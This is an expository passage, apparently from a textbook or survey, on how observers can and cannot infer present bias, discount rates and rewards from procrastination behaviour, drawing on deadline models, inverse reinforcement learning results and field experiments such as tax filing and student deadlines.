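The deadline task itself makes a strong assumption of this kind, that the effort is 1 every day. This is why a last-minute finish seems to prove that k is above 1. In the example with quiet and busy days, a naive hyperbolic agent with k = 1 makes the same choices as the undiscounted agent. An observer who assumed that the effort was always 1 would wrongly infer from a finish on day nine that k was above 1 for both agents.

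Knowing the average effort and how much it varies would not solve the problem. Heidhues and Strack show that if the observer does not know how bad the penalty is, a completely patient, time-consistent person could produce any non-falling pattern, whatever the mean and variance of effort. This is because adding the same amount to every payoff and to the penalty, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change this person's choices. Only finer details of the effort distribution, such as whether it is symmetric, could rule this person out, and observers rarely have independent evidence about those details.

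Setting several deadlines for a task may not make completion dates much more informative about preferences. Heffetz, O’Donoghue and Schneider (2023), in *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, simulated a payment with deadlines on days 20, 40 and 60 and a penalty of 20 for missing each one. Completion rates rise before each deadline and drop just after it, so the proof by Heidhues and Strack does not carry over directly. But the simulated rates for a time-consistent person were almost identical to those for a naive person with β = 0.8 whose highest possible effort was about a quarter lower. An observer with unlimited data and the right family of distributions could use the slight difference to separate the two, though Heffetz and colleagues doubt that anyone could do so in practice.

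They also considered people who forget the task on some days. Forgetting can produce patterns that no attentive person would, which gives an observer a little more evidence. But they expect forgetting to be hard to distinguish from effort in the data researchers usually have.

### Adding what a person would pay to be rid of the task

Heidhues and Strack found that an observer can narrow down β by also learning how the person values waiting. For a tax return, the observer could ask at the end of each day how much the person would pay to have someone else file it immediately with no further trouble. Their result assumes a sophisticated person and small sums of money, so each extra dollar has about the same value.

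In the two-day example, suppose people would pay 7.4 at the end of day one and 10 at the end of day two. The observer does not know the size of the penalty. With δ = 1, the first payment must satisfy

7.4 = βM + 0.4 × 10

The last term is the value of reaching the end of day two with the task undone, which happens 40 percent of the time. M is the average effort on days when the person would work on day two, multiplied by the share of days on which that happens. The equation gives M = 3.4/β. The observer knows from the completion rates that the effort is below 7.4 on 20 percent of days and between 7.4 and 10 on another 40 percent. M is therefore less than 0.2 × 7.4 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.48, so β is above 0.62.

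With more days, each pair of neighbouring days gives a similar check on β. The observer can calculate the average of the payoffs that would be high enough for the person to work on the later day but not on the earlier one. This average must lie between the person's values of waiting on the two days, so any β that puts it outside that range is wrong.

This works because the option value drops quickly once few days remain, whereas present bias makes a person willing to postpone an unpleasant job up to the end. But it takes a lot of data. In the example where the true β was 1, five days of completion probabilities and payments were consistent with any β from 0.82 to 1.28, even if the observer correctly assumed that δ was 1. Twenty days gave a precise estimate of β under the same assumption. Without that assumption, the observer could not rule out a β of 0.84 even with twenty days of data.

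### When the observer knows the discounting but not the rewards

Even if an observer knows exactly how a person discounts, the person's rewards may still be ambiguous. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) asked what an observer in this case could learn about the rewards from unlimited observations. They considered three kinds of agent in tasks that always end after a limited number of steps.

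One example is a person deciding whether to buy a gym membership. Buying it has a utility of −1, exercising has a utility of −16, and enjoying the results has a utility of 30. These events happen in that order, one step apart, and the person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Before buying, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. Once they have the membership and it is time to exercise, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

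A naive agent buys the membership and never exercises. A sophisticated agent foresees that it wouldn't exercise, so it doesn't buy the membership. A resolute agent buys it and exercises, because it sticks to the plan that was best at the start. In the deadline task, the agent that calculates its weights on day one and never updates them is resolute in this sense.

Skalse and Abate add softmax noise to each kind of agent, so an observer can infer from choice probabilities how much better one option is than another, but not how good either is on its own. If every option in a state becomes better by the same amount, the choice probabilities stay the same. Skalse and Abate prove that, for naive and sophisticated agents, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by such shifts, which can vary from state to state.

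Inferring the preferences of exponential discounters involves a similar ambiguity, but it does less harm. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a 2002 result by the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar that this is essentially the only ambiguity when the observer knows the discount factor. Suppose a person who doesn't discount gets a reward of −1 on the day they work and 8 the day after. They would make the same choices if the rewards were 3 and then 4, because the total is 7 in both cases. An observer who inferred the wrong pair would still give the right advice about whether to do the job.

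With hyperbolic discounting, the advice can be wrong. For a two-day version of the deadline task with k = 4 and no waiting cost, the table gives two sets of rewards that produce the same behaviour in a naive agent.

| | An unpleasant job | A temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Utility on the day of acting | −1 | 1.6 |
| Utility the next day | 8 | −5 |
| Utility of waiting on day one | 0 | 0.69 |
| Agent's value of acting on day one | 0.60 | 0.60 |
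| Agent's value of waiting on day one | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Agent's value of acting on day two | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Best choice without discounting | Act on either day | Never act |

Giving up on day two is worth zero in both cases. The agent therefore waits on day one and acts on day two in both, with the same choice probabilities at any level of noise. In the first case, the agent plans on day one to do the job the next day, while in the second it plans to resist the temptation the next day and then gives in. An observer who saw only the choices could not tell whether to encourage the agent or stop it.

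Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost every task of limited length where the agent's choices affect what happens next. For any reward function in such a task, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy for an exponential discounter. The result does not cover an exponential discounter who gives the next step the same relative weight as the observed agent does. For a hyperbolic agent with k = 4, that discounter has δ = 0.2, so the exception does not help an observer who wants to advise someone patient.

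The theorem allows almost any rewards, but a real observer would find some more plausible than others. Few people enjoy writing an essay and then suffer for it the next day. In the deadline task, assuming that waiting has zero utility rules out this case, because an agent who enjoyed writing would then act on day one. But the observer has to assume this about the person, since the behaviour alone does not rule the case out.

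The ambiguity also doesn't matter if the observer only wants to predict the same person's behaviour in the same task. It matters when the observer wants to know what the person would do if they discounted differently, as anyone trying to correct for procrastination must. Whether that correction is appropriate is a separate question.

### Changes of mind that need no inconsistency

Recording people's plans as well as their actions does not necessarily avoid these problems. Someone who chooses in advance to work on Tuesday and then changes their mind when Tuesday comes seems to show the reversal that defines time inconsistency, but they may have learned something in between.

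*Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2026) examines experiments in which people choose in advance and can later revise their choice. In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, about 50 percent of people chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only 20 percent chose one on the day. Researchers have often cited this as a standard example of a preference reversal.

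Strack and Taubinsky reproduce these figures with people who are entirely time-consistent. Suppose that on the day, each person has an 80 percent chance of preferring the unhealthy snack by 1 unit, and a 20 percent chance of having overeaten and preferring the healthy snack by 5. Someone who doesn't yet know which will happen should choose the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is greater than 0.8 × 1. If 38 percent of people don't know in advance and the rest do, then 50 percent choose the healthy snack in advance and 20 percent choose it on the day, and everyone who switches does so from the healthy snack to the unhealthy one.

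Their main theorem covers choices along a single scale, such as how much work to do today, where people like options less the further they are from their favourite. If the observer knows how people rank all the options in advance, time-consistent preferences can explain the data unless people prefer one option to another in advance and then always prefer the second when the time comes. If people keep to their original ranking even occasionally, the observer can explain that ranking by supposing that those occasions matter a great deal.

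This explanation gets less believable as broken plans accumulate. Suppose someone chooses every evening to work the next day but would want to stick to that choice only one time in a hundred. For the choice to make sense in advance, the benefit on that one day must be more than 99 times the average loss on the others. The theorem allows a ratio that large, but an observer who knows something about the job may reasonably reject it.

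Richer choices do not remove the problem. In an early version of the paper, Strack and Taubinsky described a person who divides consumption between two periods. The person first chooses an equal split. When the first period comes, they take either 5/7 or 1/3 of the total, with equal probability. The ratio of first-period to second-period consumption is therefore 5/2 or 1/2. With logarithmic utility, this ratio equals the importance of consumption now divided by the product of β and its expected importance later. The importance of consumption averages 1 in both periods.

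If the person has learned only how important consumption is now, that importance must be 5β/2 or β/2. The average, 3β/2, must equal 1, so β is 2/3. If the person has instead learned only about the second period, β times its importance must be 2/5 or 2. These values average 1.2 and the importance must again average 1, so β is 1.2 and the person gives extra weight to the future. A mixture of the two kinds of news gives β = 1. The same choices therefore imply present bias, no bias or the opposite bias, depending on what the person learned and when.

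There is some evidence that these everyday changes in taste are large. Strack and Taubinsky cite a food-choice experiment that measured people's revisions on two occasions. The correlation between occasions was only 0.2 to 0.33. They calculate that stable differences between people explain just 4 to 11 percent of the variation in revisions.

### What further assumptions and data can settle

Heidhues and Strack stress that present bias may still be a major reason why people finish at the last minute. They argue that completion dates alone cannot establish this, so researchers also need other data or assumptions.

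One option is to assume more about how effort varies. According to Heidhues and Strack, the US tax-filing study *Procrastination in the Field* showed that β can be identified if people are naive, the observer knows δ, and the daily shocks follow a logistic distribution with known variance. The study then tested its estimates by predicting behaviour not used to fit the model, which can reveal a bad assumption even when the model fits well.

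A practical reason to accept assumptions of this kind is that they let researchers predict the effects of changes that past data do not cover. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars had been high for so long that researchers could not tell from past data what would happen if the government lowered it. They could predict this only by estimating what car owners wanted and simulating their response. Similarly, a university that had always had the same deadline would need a model of its students' preferences to predict the effect of moving it.

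Another option is to change the incentives and observe the response. In the two-day example, suppose the penalty rises from 10 to 13. People with β = 1 would now work on day two even if it were hard. On day one, they would expect waiting to cost 8.2, so they would work if the day were ordinary as well as if it were easy, and 60 percent would finish then. People with β = 0.5 would also work on day two however hard it was, but only 20 percent would finish on day one.

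If the observer saw 60 percent finish on day one and everyone else on day two, β = 0.5 could not explain the data under any distribution of effort. The higher penalty can speed people up on day one only if the effort on some days is greater than 10. But they work on all such days when the penalty feels like 13β, so 13β must be greater than 10. This rules out any β below 0.77, whether people are naive or sophisticated. The calculation assumes that effort follows the same distribution under both penalties. Heffetz and colleagues found near-identical curves, which suggests that smaller or less convenient changes in incentives would reveal much less.

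Changing which days are available can also reveal whether someone is naive. Freeman (2021), in *Revealing Naïveté and Sophistication from Procrastination and Preproperation*, shows that adding a day when someone could do the task but doesn't can make a naive person finish later and a sophisticated person finish earlier.

Both effects occur in the original nine-day task with k = 4 and R = 8. Suppose the library is closed on day two, so no one can work then. The naive agent compares working on day one, worth 0.60, with working on day three, worth 0.49, and works at once. If the library is open on day two, the agent plans to work then, fails to do so, and finishes on day nine. If the library is instead closed on day three, the sophisticated agent can leave the job until day two, because it knows that its day-two self would not want to wait until day five. If the library is open on day three,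 its day-two self would wait, so the agent does the job on day one. In both cases the extra day changes when the agent works, although the agent never works on that day. The comparison requires the effort to be the same every day, or at least predictable.

A third option is to measure how strongly people prefer one choice to another. Suppose the people in the snack example would pay $1 in advance to have the healthy snack. On the day, they would pay $1 for the unhealthy one 80 percent of the time and $5 for the healthy one 20 percent of the time. On average, they now value the healthy snack at $0.20 more than the unhealthy one (0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1). If they were time-consistent, this average would equal the $1 they offered in advance. Strack and Taubinsky show that prices like these can identify the size of the inconsistency, as long as what people learn in the meantime does not change how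 much they value the money. This is plausible for a few dollars paid later, but less so for large sums, because an unexpected bill may make someone value money more than they did the week before.

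## What people do before real deadlines, and which further measurements help

The last-minute finisher in the deadline task does nothing for eight days and then does the whole job on the ninth. In records of real work, people often delay, but rarely in exactly this pattern.

### How common the last-minute finish is

Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, studied psychology students at New York University who had to take part in seven hours of research during a 109-day semester. Most sessions lasted half an hour or an hour, students chose their own dates, and there were enough sessions for everyone. Finishing early earned no extra credit. Among the 93 students who did the required hours and then stopped, the mean completion day was 77.5. The earliest finished on day 25 and the latest on day 103, six days before the semester ended. The average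 student did 1.7 of the seven hours in the last third of the semester, less than the 2.3 hours that working at a steady pace would have meant.

These 93 students may have been more prompt than most. They were among the quarter of the class who volunteered for a follow-up study, and they do not include 21 volunteers who did fewer than seven hours. The instructor had also told everyone to do a first session within two weeks.

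US tax returns are closer to a one-off job. Scientific American's *Let's Make Tax Day a Month Earlier* gives official figures for tax year 2015 showing that 25 percent of filers submitted between 1 and 22 April and 10 percent submitted after the deadline. At least 65 percent had therefore filed before April. Many had good reason to file early, since 73 percent received a refund, which averaged $2,860.

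Some people never finish a task they have been given. Le Bouc and Pessiglione (2022), in *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, gave 43 people ten administrative forms to fill in at home within 30 days. Six never returned the forms, even though they would not be paid for the study until they did. Almost all the others delayed to some extent.

It is hard to give a single figure for the pure pattern, because people could spread the research hours and the forms over several days, but an observer should not treat it as the typical way to meet a deadline. A late rush in a group's total work can also mislead, because the group may include both people who work steadily and people who leave everything late. Sun's *Modeling Students' Procrastination in Higher Education* describes each student's rush with an exponential curve, whose rate measures how sharply that student's work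 increases near the deadline. But a high rate could come from steep discounting, a small reward or a busy month.

### Three models of the same students

In *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, Chebolu and Dayan (2024) analysed 173 students from the same course, including those who did extra sessions. A clustering algorithm sorted their progress curves into eight groups. Three groups finished early at different speeds, and two worked steadily. One worked at the beginning and the end, one did most of its work at some point in between, and one did most of its work near the deadline.

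Chebolu and Dayan then simulated students who had 16 weeks to complete at least 14 half-hour units. Each week, the student decided how many units to attempt, and each attempt succeeded with a fixed probability. A student with a low probability of success needed to start sooner.

In the exponential version, the credit arrives at the end of the semester. A student who does not discount starts immediately, but one with a discount factor of 0.9 a week waits until near the end. The earlier proof that an exponential discounter never finishes late does not apply here, because it assumed that the reward comes a day after the work. Here the reward comes on a fixed date, so waiting postpones only the effort. In week one, effort planned for week sixteen has a weight of 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21. The student plans from the start to work late, and does so. An observer who assumed the deadline task's timing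 would wrongly conclude that the student kept breaking plans.

The exponential model can also produce the other patterns. Students who underestimate their chance of success start earlier than they need to and do most of the work in the middle of the semester. If several hours in one week are much more tiring than the same hours spread out, students work steadily. If students feel rewarded as soon as they reach seven hours, discounting makes them hurry, unless long weeks are very tiring.

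To simulate broken plans, Chebolu and Dayan used a weekly discount factor of 0.5 for effort and 0.9 for reward, and delivered the reward as soon as the student met the requirement. In week one, the student plans to start in week three, but in week three plans to start in week five, and keeps postponing until the end.

A one-unit job shows why this happens. Suppose the effort w and the reward R both come on the day of the work. Putting the job off for a week makes the effort feel smaller by 0.5w and the reward by 0.1R, so the student waits if R is below 5w. The comparison is the same each week until the last, when the student works if R is above w. If a single discount factor applied to both effort and reward, waiting would never be better than doing a worthwhile job at once. The simulated students also stopped delaying when the reward was large enough.

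In the remaining model, the student doesn't break plans or discount the future. Boring studies are always available, but interesting ones have only a 5 percent chance of appearing each week. If an interesting study is worth enough, the student waits for one and does most of the work when it appears, or near the deadline if none does. If interesting studies disappear quickly, the student works in separate bursts.

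| Pattern of work | Exponential discounting | Separate discount factors | Waiting for interesting studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (three groups) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if interest adds little |
| Steady (two groups) | Yes | One group | No |
| Beginning and end | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Mostly in the middle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Near the deadline | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three models can reproduce the behaviour of students who worked near the deadline, but they imply very different things about those students. In the model with interesting studies, a late finish is a sign of patience, because a student with a discount factor of 0.9 would rather have a small reward now than wait for a better one, and so would not delay.

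Chebolu and Dayan compared the simulated curves with the real ones by eye, so their results show which explanations are possible, not how many students each one fits. Zhang and Ma (2019), in *Procrastination in Rational Agents*, had already found another possible explanation. For some people, getting started may take most of the effort, so one long session takes less effort than two short ones. In one example, the total effort is 0.4 for doing the whole job in a day, but 0.57 for splitting it evenly over two days. If the reward comes after the deadline, the best plan for such a person is to do everything on the last day.

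*Now or later* fits a model to each student's progress in the same course, which gives more information than a completion date. Discounting, effort and the probability of success all helped to explain the delays. The fitted discount factors also correlated with the students' choices about money and with their self-reported impulsivity and procrastination. This is better evidence that the factors measure discounting than a good fit alone, since a factor that merely absorbed errors in the model would not be expected to correlate with choices about money. But the correlations show only that the model ranks students roughly correctly, and the fitted values could all be too high or too low.

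A more controlled task could rule out some of these explanations in advance. Ma and colleagues gave 611 people a week-long online reading task with many units and fitted two models to each person's progress. One model calculates the exact value of working now, and the other estimates it by simulating future progress. Chebolu and Dayan recommend tasks that are equally boring throughout, so that nobody has a reason to wait for a better one, and rewards that arrive at a clearly stated time.

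### What the tax data add

*Procrastination in the Field* used the records of around 22,000 low-income US tax filers to compare when people filed with estimates of when exponential discounters would file. The two differed substantially, especially as the deadline approached. A model with present bias fitted the data better and matched the increase in filing near the deadline.

That result depends on the logistic distribution the researchers assumed for daily effort, so Heidhues and Strack's warning about wrong distributions applies to it. We should also expect part of the better fit, because present bias gives the model an extra parameter. *Procrastination in the Field* therefore tests both theories on data not used to fit them.

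### Measuring discounting separately

If an observer could measure k in some other way, a last-minute finish would limit R to a single range of values. Zhang and Ma tried to measure k using choices about money. Two weeks after the semester ended, students chose 51 times between a smaller sum immediately and a larger one up to 180 days later. Any of these choices could determine a real payment.

Students who discounted money more steeply tended to work their research hours later. The correlation was 0.28, so discounting accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in timing. The correlation between discounting and the day of completion was 0.21, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 84. The two correlations are too similar to show that discounting affects when people work but not when they finish, and Zhang and Ma leave that question open.

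The highest estimate of k was about 0.25 a day. With the textbook's numbers, only someone with a k above 1 would finish the deadline task at the last minute, so none of these students would. But the test could not have identified anyone with a k that high, because Zhang and Ma excluded students who always chose the same option. The immediate sums were at least $10 and the delayed ones at most $35, so someone with k = 4 would value $35 tomorrow at $7 and take the immediate money every time.

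A more basic problem with using money is that a preference for earlier payment is hard to interpret. *Procrastination and Impatience* (Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) reports that, among students who gave up a return of more than 2 percent over two weeks to get a cheque immediately, 57.8 percent took more than two weeks to cash it and 31.4 percent took more than four. They may have been impatient for the money but kept putting off the trip to the bank. Or they may have wanted the cheque in hand in case the researchers failed to pay later, in which case their choice had little to do with discounting.

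Le Bouc and Pessiglione measured the discounting of effort and reward separately. People made hypothetical choices, for example between a few sit-ups soon and more sit-ups later, or between a few pieces of sushi soon and more later. On average, they discounted effort more steeply than reward. Those who discounted effort most steeply took longest to return the forms, whereas reward discounting had no significant effect. These results fit Chebolu and Dayan's simulation with separate discount factors better than they fit the deadline task, which uses one k for both.

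The measured rate also depends on how the researchers ask. In a pilot with eight people, each effort had a fixed date, and people showed no preference for later dates and, if anything, preferred earlier ones. When the later option meant doing the effort at any time up to a deadline, a larger group preferred to delay. The deadline version is closer to everyday procrastination, but people who choose the later option may value being able to pick a convenient day.

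The forms also allowed a test of whether people make one plan or decide again each day. In one model, the person chooses the best date at the start and keeps to it. In the other, the person decides each day by comparing working now with working on each remaining date, as a naive agent does. Both models used the discount rates measured in the laboratory. The data favoured the daily-decision model by odds of about 700 million to one, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with the actual delays, so it is still a poor guide to when a particular person will finish. It also assumes that everyone finishes by the deadline, so the comparison left out the six people who did not.

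### What demand for deadlines reveals

Choosing a binding deadline can reveal whether someone knows they tend to delay. Suppose that on the evening before day one, we offer a binding day-one deadline to two agents with k = 4 and R = 7. The sophisticated agent knows it would otherwise wait until day three. At that evening's weights, it values working on day one at 0.58 and on day three at 0.32, so it would pay for the deadline. The naive agent expects to work on day one anyway, so it would pay nothing.

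A refusal is harder to interpret. With R = 8, the sophisticated agent already works on day one, so it would not pay for the deadline either. A time-consistent agent would also refuse.

In *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2020), students alphabetized lists of 150 or 200 words. One group had a week to do a single list for $20. Another had two weeks to do up to three lists for $15 each. Some students had only the final deadline, some could set themselves earlier ones, and some of those with three lists had evenly spaced deadlines imposed on them. Students who missed a deadline lost the payment for that list. The experimenters paid students a fixed time after completion, so, as in the deadline task, the effort came first and the reward soon after.

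Of the students who could set a deadline for a single list, 31 percent did. With three lists, between 33 and 62 percent set one for the first list, depending on the session. In Heidhues and Strack's setting, where each day's effort is independent of the last, nobody should want an earlier deadline. If effort can stay high or low for several days, as Bisin and Hyndman allow, a sophisticated person may benefit from an earlier deadline.

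The deadlines did not help students finish, however.

| Deadlines | Single lists completed | Lists completed when there were three |
|---|---|---|
| Final deadline only | 46% | 47% |
| Earlier deadlines imposed | Not tested | 41% |
| Students could set earlier deadlines | 57% | 37% |

The difference for a single list was not statistically significant. With three lists, students who could set deadlines completed significantly fewer than those who had only a final deadline. Mistakes explain part of this gap, because the software told students that a list contained an error but not where it was. Students who started a few hours before the deadline therefore often ran out of time. Their chance of completing the list was below 50 percent, compared with at least 70 percent for those who started a week or more ahead. Of the students who gave up on the first list, 92 percent did not attempt the second.

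Bisin and Hyndman used survey answers to predict who would set a deadline, and classified the 42 percent of students with a predicted probability above one half as present-biased. These students finished later than the others when there was a single list, as the theory predicts, but not when there were three. Bisin and Hyndman suggest that repeated tasks prompt people to control themselves, and that the students did not foresee this when they set their deadlines.

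The classification assumes that setting a deadline indicates present bias. It may instead identify busy students, since those who set deadlines also had more minor assignments and spent more time socialising. It also provides little information about naive students, who should see no need for a deadline. The survey gave some evidence on them by asking students how they would ideally divide restaurant vouchers between two years and how they expected to divide them. About 21 percent of those in the three-list groups expected to use more in the first year than they thought ideal but were not among the predicted deadline-setters.

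Students did not seem to be using deadlines as reminders. In a further session, nobody would pay $3 for daily reminders, and a quarter refused free ones. When reminders were available, 31 of 39 students set a deadline, compared with 6 of 16 when they were not. If students had been using deadlines as reminders, fewer should have set one when reminders were available.

### What predictions reveal

Asking people what they expect to do measures naivety more directly. Suppose someone chooses how many tasks, a, to do on a given day. The effort is a²/2, and each task brings a later payment worth p. When the person chooses for a future day, β applies equally to the effort and the payment, so they choose a = p. On the day itself, β applies only to the payment, so they choose a = βp. Beforehand, they predict that they will choose β̂p. If p is 10 and the person plans 10 tasks, predicts 9.6 and does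 8, then β is 0.8 and β̂ is 0.96, so they anticipated a fifth of the shortfall.

Augenblick and Rabin ran an experiment of this kind with unpleasant tasks and several rates of pay. Bisin and Hyndman report that participants showed strong present bias and anticipated only 10 to 24 percent of it. For someone with β = 0.8, that means a β̂ between about 0.95 and 0.98. In the deadline task, an agent with β = 0.8 and β̂ = 0.85 already delays until day nine, so someone with the same β and a β̂ in that higher range would behave like a fully naive agent.

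Asking people when they expect to start a task would be more informative about procrastination than asking whether they expect to finish it. Before starting, Bisin and Hyndman's students with a single list and no early deadline gave themselves a 91 percent chance of finishing, but only 46 percent did. This gap is not clear evidence of naivety, because 41 percent of the group submitted at least one list and never got it right. They may have predicted their effort correctly and underestimated the difficulty of the task.

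People can also overestimate how much free time they will have. Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020), in *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, designed an experiment to distinguish this optimism from present bias. In the morning, participants divided tasks between later that day and two days later. In the evening, they could move tasks to the later date. A week later, the experimenters told some of them how much work they had put off and how inaccurate their predicted bedtimes had been.

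This information should not make a present-biased person more willing to work in the evening, though it may make them want to commit in advance. Someone who had been too optimistic about their free time should make a more realistic plan. Breig and colleagues found both responses. Among people who had put work off in the first week, those who received the information put off less in the second week and were more willing to commit. Breig and colleagues classified 25 percent of the people who received the information and had put work off as present-biased, 39 percent as having mistaken beliefs and 21 percent as both. The other 15 percent fitted neither explanation.

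The same test would work less well in the deadline task. A naive agent with k = 4 and R = 8 that learned about its habit would become sophisticated and work on day one. An optimist might also start sooner, so the observer could not distinguish the two by completion date.

People's answers can even depend on when they are asked. Breig and colleagues report that Augenblick and Rabin's participants volunteered for less future work when asked just after doing some tasks than just before. They may have been projecting their tiredness onto the future, or they may have learned from the tasks how unpleasant the work was.

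### Varying the reward and the deadline

A person's predictions and demand for deadlines mainly show whether they are naive. To estimate R and k, an observer can change the reward or the deadline and see whether the person finishes at a different time. The task should be equally dull each time, and payment should always come the day after the work, so that the person has no other reason to wait.

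Suppose a naive hyperbolic agent has k = 4 and R = 8, as before. The observer knows that w is 1 and ε is 0.1, but not R or k. If the agent finishes the original job at the last minute, the observer can infer only that k is above 1 and R is above 2.8.

The observer first offers the same reward with longer deadlines. On the last useful day, the agent works only if the reward is above 1 + k, which is 5. After 28 waits the reward has fallen to 5.2 and the agent works, but after 32 waits it has fallen to 4.8 and the agent gives up. The observer can infer that R − 2.8 is above 1 + k and R − 3.2 is below it, so R − k lies between 3.8 and 4.2.

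The observer then returns to the original deadline and raises the reward. Once the reward exceeds 8.875, the agent works on day one. The table shows how each result narrows the possible values.

| Offer | When the agent works | Possible k | Possible R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original job | Day nine | Above 1 | Above 2.8 |
| Last useful day after 28 waits | Last useful day | | |
| Last useful day after 32 waits | Never | Above 2.9 | Above 6.7 |
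| Original deadline, reward up 25% | Day one | 2.9 to 5.8 | 6.7 to 10.0 |
| Original deadline, reward up 10% | Day nine | | |
| Original deadline, reward up 15% | Day one | 3.7 to 4.6 | 7.5 to 8.8 |

The longer deadlines show how far apart R and k are, but both could still be very large. The higher rewards set an upper limit on both, because an agent with a large R and k would need a bigger increase in reward to start on day one.

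Raising the reward also helps to identify the discount curve. A quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.2, δ = 1 and R = 8 also needs a reward above 5 to work on the last useful day. It would respond to the longer deadlines in the same way, but no increase in the reward would make it work on day one.

The observer can estimate R without knowing the curve by keeping the original deadline and cutting the reward. At 75 percent of R, the agent still finishes, with a reward of 5.2 on day nine. At 70 percent it gives up, because that reward has fallen to 4.8. The smallest reward that will get the agent to work on the last day must be the same as in the jobs with longer deadlines, so 0.7R − 0.8 is less than R − 2.8, and 0.75R − 0.8 is greater than R − 3.2. R must therefore be between 6.7 and 9.6, whether the agent is hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic.

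These ranges assume that the agent makes no random errors. With the reward up 10 percent, waiting on day one beats working by only 0.007. At α = 10 the agent is almost equally likely to choose either, so the observer would have to repeat the offer many times to find the threshold. The design also assumes that 10 percent more money is worth 10 percent more to the person, which is more plausible for small payments than for large ones.

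It would be a bigger problem if the effort the task takes varied from day to day. Someone who has quiet and busy days may start earlier for a higher reward because they would lose more by missing the deadline, rather than because they discount hyperbolically. *A normative account of procrastination and its correlates, consequences, and interventions* likewise predicts that reward size affects delay in fully rational people. The observer could ask people each morning how busy they are, or use a task short enough to fit into almost any day.

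Repetition may change what people do. The design requires giving the same person at least six jobs, and more if that person makes errors. In Bisin and Hyndman's experiment, the students classified as present-biased delayed when they had one list but not when they had three. An observer could instead give each job to a different person, but would then need to know how R and k vary between people.

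## Whether the inferred discounting is an error or part of what the person wants

Even if an observer knows for certain that an agent is naive, with R = 8 and k = 4, that doesn't settle whether the agent should have started earlier. Without discounting, the delay reduced its net gain from 7, for working on day one, to 6.2. But on each of the eight days it waited, the agent preferred working the next day to working at once, so each wait was right by that day's preferences.

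The agent did not get what it chose, however. The table gives the value of three outcomes at each day's weights.

| Day | Work that day | Work the next day, as planned | Work on day nine, as happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

On each of the first seven days, the agent would rather have worked at once than on day nine. Waiting led to what it wanted only on day eight. On day one it wanted to delay by one day, which would have lost 0.1. The other 0.7 of the loss came from a false belief about what it would do later, and that belief is an error whether or not the discounting is one.

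Whether the discounting is an error or part of what the agent wants matters more for a naive agent with k = 4 and R = 3. Without discounting, this agent would gain 2 by working on day one. As before, it keeps planning to work the next day but never finds it worthwhile to work at once. Correcting its beliefs would not help, because if it foresaw its own choices, it would stop expecting to do the job but still not do it. The observer has to decide which of the agent's preferences count in order to advise it.

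### Judging by long-run preferences

O'Donoghue and Rabin judge a person's choices from the viewpoint of an imaginary earlier period, when the person has no decision to make and weights all later periods equally. They argue that present bias is usually a self-control problem, in which people pursue immediate gratification day after day. Akerlof had gone further and treated the extra weight on today's effort as a kind of illusion.

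The agent's own preferences give this standard some support. One day before the task begins, the agent with k = 4 and R = 8 values working on day one at 0.69 and working on day two at 0.50. It starts to prefer day two only when day one arrives.

A stricter standard, the Pareto test, calls one course of action better than another only if no day's self prefers the other. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider this too strong, because a single dissenting self can prevent any verdict. In the deadline task, the selves on days one to seven prefer a rule of working immediately whenever the job is undone to what the agent did, and the day-nine self works either way. But the day-eight self prefers to wait, so the Pareto test cannot recommend the rule. If the rule allowed waiting on day eight, it would be better for seven selves and worse for none. The naive agent's behaviour therefore fails even the Pareto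 test, though not every delay does.

Critics object that judging by an early self's preferences is unfair to the later selves. Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, show that the earliest self's preferences agree with a Pareto test across all the selves if the problem has enough decision points, sometimes as few as three. This answers the objection where the two tests agree, but it doesn't help with the agent whose reward is 3, because whichever day's self has to do the job would prefer not to do it.

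Another approach is to ask whether the later selves could compensate the present one. Rasmusen (2012) treats the harm people do to their later selves as an "internality", by analogy with the harm a polluter does to others. In the deadline task with R = 8, a treat worth 0.1 today would be just enough to make the agent work on day one, even if it reduced the next day's reward to 7.9. The selves on both days would be better off than if the agent worked on day two. Rasmusen warns that such arguments depend on whether the later self has enough to offer and whether the tempted self would accept the deal.

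Peysakhovich avoids choosing between days by dividing the person into two systems that both exist every day. System 1 is fast and favours immediate pleasure, while system 2 deliberates and can overrule system 1, but loses some utility by doing so. This loss is ψ times the pleasure that system 1 gives up. For example, system 1 values a doughnut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while system 2 values them at −1 and 1. If ψ is 3, choosing the smoothie is worth 1 − 3 = −2 to system 2, so the person eats the doughnut, which is worth −1.

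This gives a consistent standard, but only because Peysakhovich assumes that system 2's utility is the person's true utility. In the model, persuading this person to resist the doughnut would make them worse off, with a utility of −2, whereas removing the doughnut would leave them with the smoothie's utility of 1 and nothing to resist. Similarly, removing the option to delay may be kinder than urging someone to overcome their reluctance.

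Peysakhovich also simulated people walking around a grid with a doughnut and a smoothie on it. An observer who assumed a single rational actor inferred that they liked doughnuts, because those who started near the doughnut ate it. That observer would offer them a doughnut rather than nothing, which would harm them by system 2's standard. The observer made this mistake despite having plenty of data and knowing the true discount rates. An observer with the correct two-system model inferred that only system 1 liked doughnuts.

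### Discounting as a forecasting error

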